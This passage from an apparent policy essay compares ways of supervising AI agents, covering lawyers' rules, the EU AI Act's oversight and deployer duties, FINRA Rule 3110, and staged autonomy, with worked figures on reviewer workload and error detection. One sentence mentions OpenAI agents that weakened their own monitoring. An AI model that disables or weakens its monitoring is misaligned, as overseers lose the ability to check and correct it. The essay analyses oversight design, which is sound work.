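| Legal advice | Yes | Often only the client | Mostly, though gaps are hard to see | Hours or days |
| Ranking job applicants | Usually not | Rejected applicants, who seldom see the reasons | Hardly, because nobody learns how they would have performed | Days, but for many applicants |
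| Buying and selling shares | Often | The customer and regulators | Yes for the order, less so for the strategy | Sometimes less than a second |

The licence may matter less than it seems. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and the plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later. As Elish recounts, one pilot kept raising the nose when he should have lowered it. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Having licences and their own lives to lose did not help the pilots understand what was happening.

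Penalties can make reviewers more careful, but they do not give reviewers the information to recognise an error or the time to act on it before it causes harm. A field should therefore check whether its reviewers have both before it copies the lawyers' rules.

If an agent takes *N* actions a day that need review, and each review takes *t* minutes, the firm needs *Nt*/480 reviewers working eight-hour days. At two minutes per review, an intake agent with 30 outgoing messages a day needs an eighth of one person's day. A trading agent that places 10,000 orders a day would need about 42 people, and they still couldn't stop a trade that takes effect in a second. For that agent, the firm has to set limits in advance, such as a maximum order size, and make people responsible for choosing them.

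### Legal work without an opponent

Even for lawyers, the rules may work less well outside court. They apply equally to lawyers who handle deals or work in-house, but the best-known sanctions over AI all concern court filings, where someone else had a reason to look for mistakes.

Suppose lawyers review 1,000 AI drafts, each with one error, and catch 800 of the errors. If the drafts are briefs, and opponents and judges catch half of the remaining 200, 100 errors go unnoticed. If they are letters of advice, and clients notice only a tenth of the 200, 180 go unnoticed. The lawyers also hear about only 20 of the errors they missed instead of 100, so they learn much less about where the agent goes wrong.

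Outsiders are more likely to catch a mistake in a contract than in a letter of advice, but less likely than in a brief. When the twelve-lawyer firm's agent drafts the purchase contract for the buildings, the seller's lawyer will read every word. But if the draft omits a protection for the buyer, the seller's lawyer has little reason to mention it. If a bank is lending the buyer money, its lawyers are more likely to point out the omission, because they also want to know whether the tenants can leave.

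Often nobody but the client reads a piece of advice. A client who is wrongly told she has no claim will probably drop the matter, and nobody will discover the error. An agent's advice leaves a written record, unlike much of what lawyers say on the telephone. Each month, the firm could have a lawyer who does not supervise the agent reread 20 randomly chosen pieces of it. Without some check like this, the rules rely heavily on the supervising lawyer's conscience.

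### The European Union's design

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the developer of a system (the "provider") and the organisation using it (the "deployer"). The relevant duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. They probably wouldn't cover an agent that a private law firm uses to read leases.

Suppose an employer buys a system that ranks job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. How much oversight the system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context, much as in California's guidance for lawyers.

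Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must then assign overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must tell applicants that it is using the system and, if it controls the system's logs, keep them for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents certain risks even when used as instructed, the employer must suspend use of the system and inform the developer and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately.

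These duties correct a weakness in the lawyers' rules, because a reviewer can hardly stop a system that has no stop button. An explanatory passage in the Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that developers should, where appropriate, build in limits that the system cannot override. Such limits would have helped against the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring, but not necessarily in the midnight example, where the supplier removed the limit.

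Responsibility is still divided awkwardly between developers and employers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 makes the developer responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, while the employer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. They argue that both should be responsible for it. A developer who reads the duty narrowly might think a warning label is enough, but a tired reviewer who knows about the bias still has no more time to check the work.

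Enforcement would be difficult too. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and that for many decisions nobody knows what the correct outcome was. They suggest that experts could examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps on decisions. If a supervisor approved 200 emails in ten minutes, or three seconds each, the time stamps would show that the review was too quick, without any need for a psychological experiment.

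None of this has been properly tested yet. The duties for systems in areas such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay covers the duties of both developers and deployers, since it applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

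### How brokerages supervise

American brokerages have supervision rules closer to the lawyers' but more detailed. Their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), requires them in *3110. Supervision* to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. The rule leaves final responsibility with the firm itself.

The rule requires the firm to write down its procedures and assign each registered employee to a supervisor. A registered principal, a senior person qualified to supervise, must review the firm's transactions and document each review in writing. The firm must also examine its businesses at least once a year and keep a list of who supervised what, and when.

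Supervisors may not supervise their own activities or have their pay decided by people they supervise. A firm too small to comply must record why, and how its arrangements still meet the general standard. The twelve-lawyer firm could easily adopt this rule by having someone besides the partner who set up the intake agent check it, since that partner would be embarrassed if it failed.

Naming the supervisor also settles who is personally liable. According to FINRA, an individual can be liable under the rule only if the firm gave that person the duty to supervise, expressly or by implication. If nobody has that duty, the firm is still responsible. Most American bars discipline only individual lawyers, although New York and New Jersey can also discipline law firms. Other states could consider disciplining firms over agents, because an agent's failure at night may result from several small decisions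 by different people.

Rule 3110 has the same gap as Rule 5.3, however. It requires firms to supervise each "associated person", and an AI agent is not a person. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's oversight report for 2026, says that FINRA's rules are technologically neutral, so they apply to AI as to any other tool. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to data, where to put human oversight and how to track the agent's actions. It also suggests recording which version of a model the firm used and when.

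Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, acknowledges in the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may lack the "transparency and predictability" that traditional supervision assumes. Ruppert lists agents that execute trades among the types that brokerages are beginning to explore. The post creates no new requirements, so although the securities industry has better records than lawyers do, it has no clearer answer about agents.

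Written evidence is also limited, because it proves that a supervisor signed something but not that the supervisor read it. Lawyers who adopt the paperwork should also plant errors or otherwise test whether the review works.

### Earning autonomy in stages

Another possible design starts with close supervision and relaxes it as the system builds a track record. For example, a state could let an AI prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

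Even if the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper confidence bound). After 500 cases with no errors found, the bound falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only half of them, the bounds double to about 6% and 1.2%.

The weekly sample is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week and the physician checks 20. If a fault affects one patient in 20, the physician has about a 64% chance of seeing it in the first week. If it affects one in 200, the chance is under 10%, and the fault has about an even chance of going unnoticed for seven weeks. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, which the patient can stop using, but not for a drug that can do permanent damage.

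A law firm could use the same stages for its intake agent's routine requests for facts. A person would approve the first 100 before they are sent, review the next 400 after they are sent, and then check a sample of the rest. A person should always approve engagement letters before they are sent, and the firm should return to the first stage for everything whenever the supplier changes the model.

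The four designs divide the work as follows:

| Design | The person reviewing | The organisation | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' rules | Understands, controls and checks the agent | Managers set policies, train people and make reasonable efforts | No direct duty |
| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | Monitors the system and can override or stop it | Chooses competent overseers, keeps logs and reports incidents | Builds in controls and explains the system's limits |
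| FINRA Rule 3110 | Reviews as a named supervisor and leaves written evidence | Keeps final responsibility and reviews its business every year | No direct duty |
| Staged supervision, as in the acne example | A physician approves, then reviews, then samples | Follows the stages | Keeps the AI to the short list of creams |

Incident reporting may be the most useful practice for lawyers to borrow. If a supplier's update disables a safety block at one law firm, fifty other firms may have the same fault, but the first firm has no general duty to warn the regulator. A bar could require firms to report serious agent failures within a few days, and the bar could then alert every firm using the product.

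Such a report would have to leave out client information, which Rule 1.6 protects. The product, its version, the time and the type of failure would usually be enough. Lawyers might fear that a report would lead to discipline. The bar could promise not to use the report as evidence against a firm that sent it promptly, but it could still investigate any complaint from the client.
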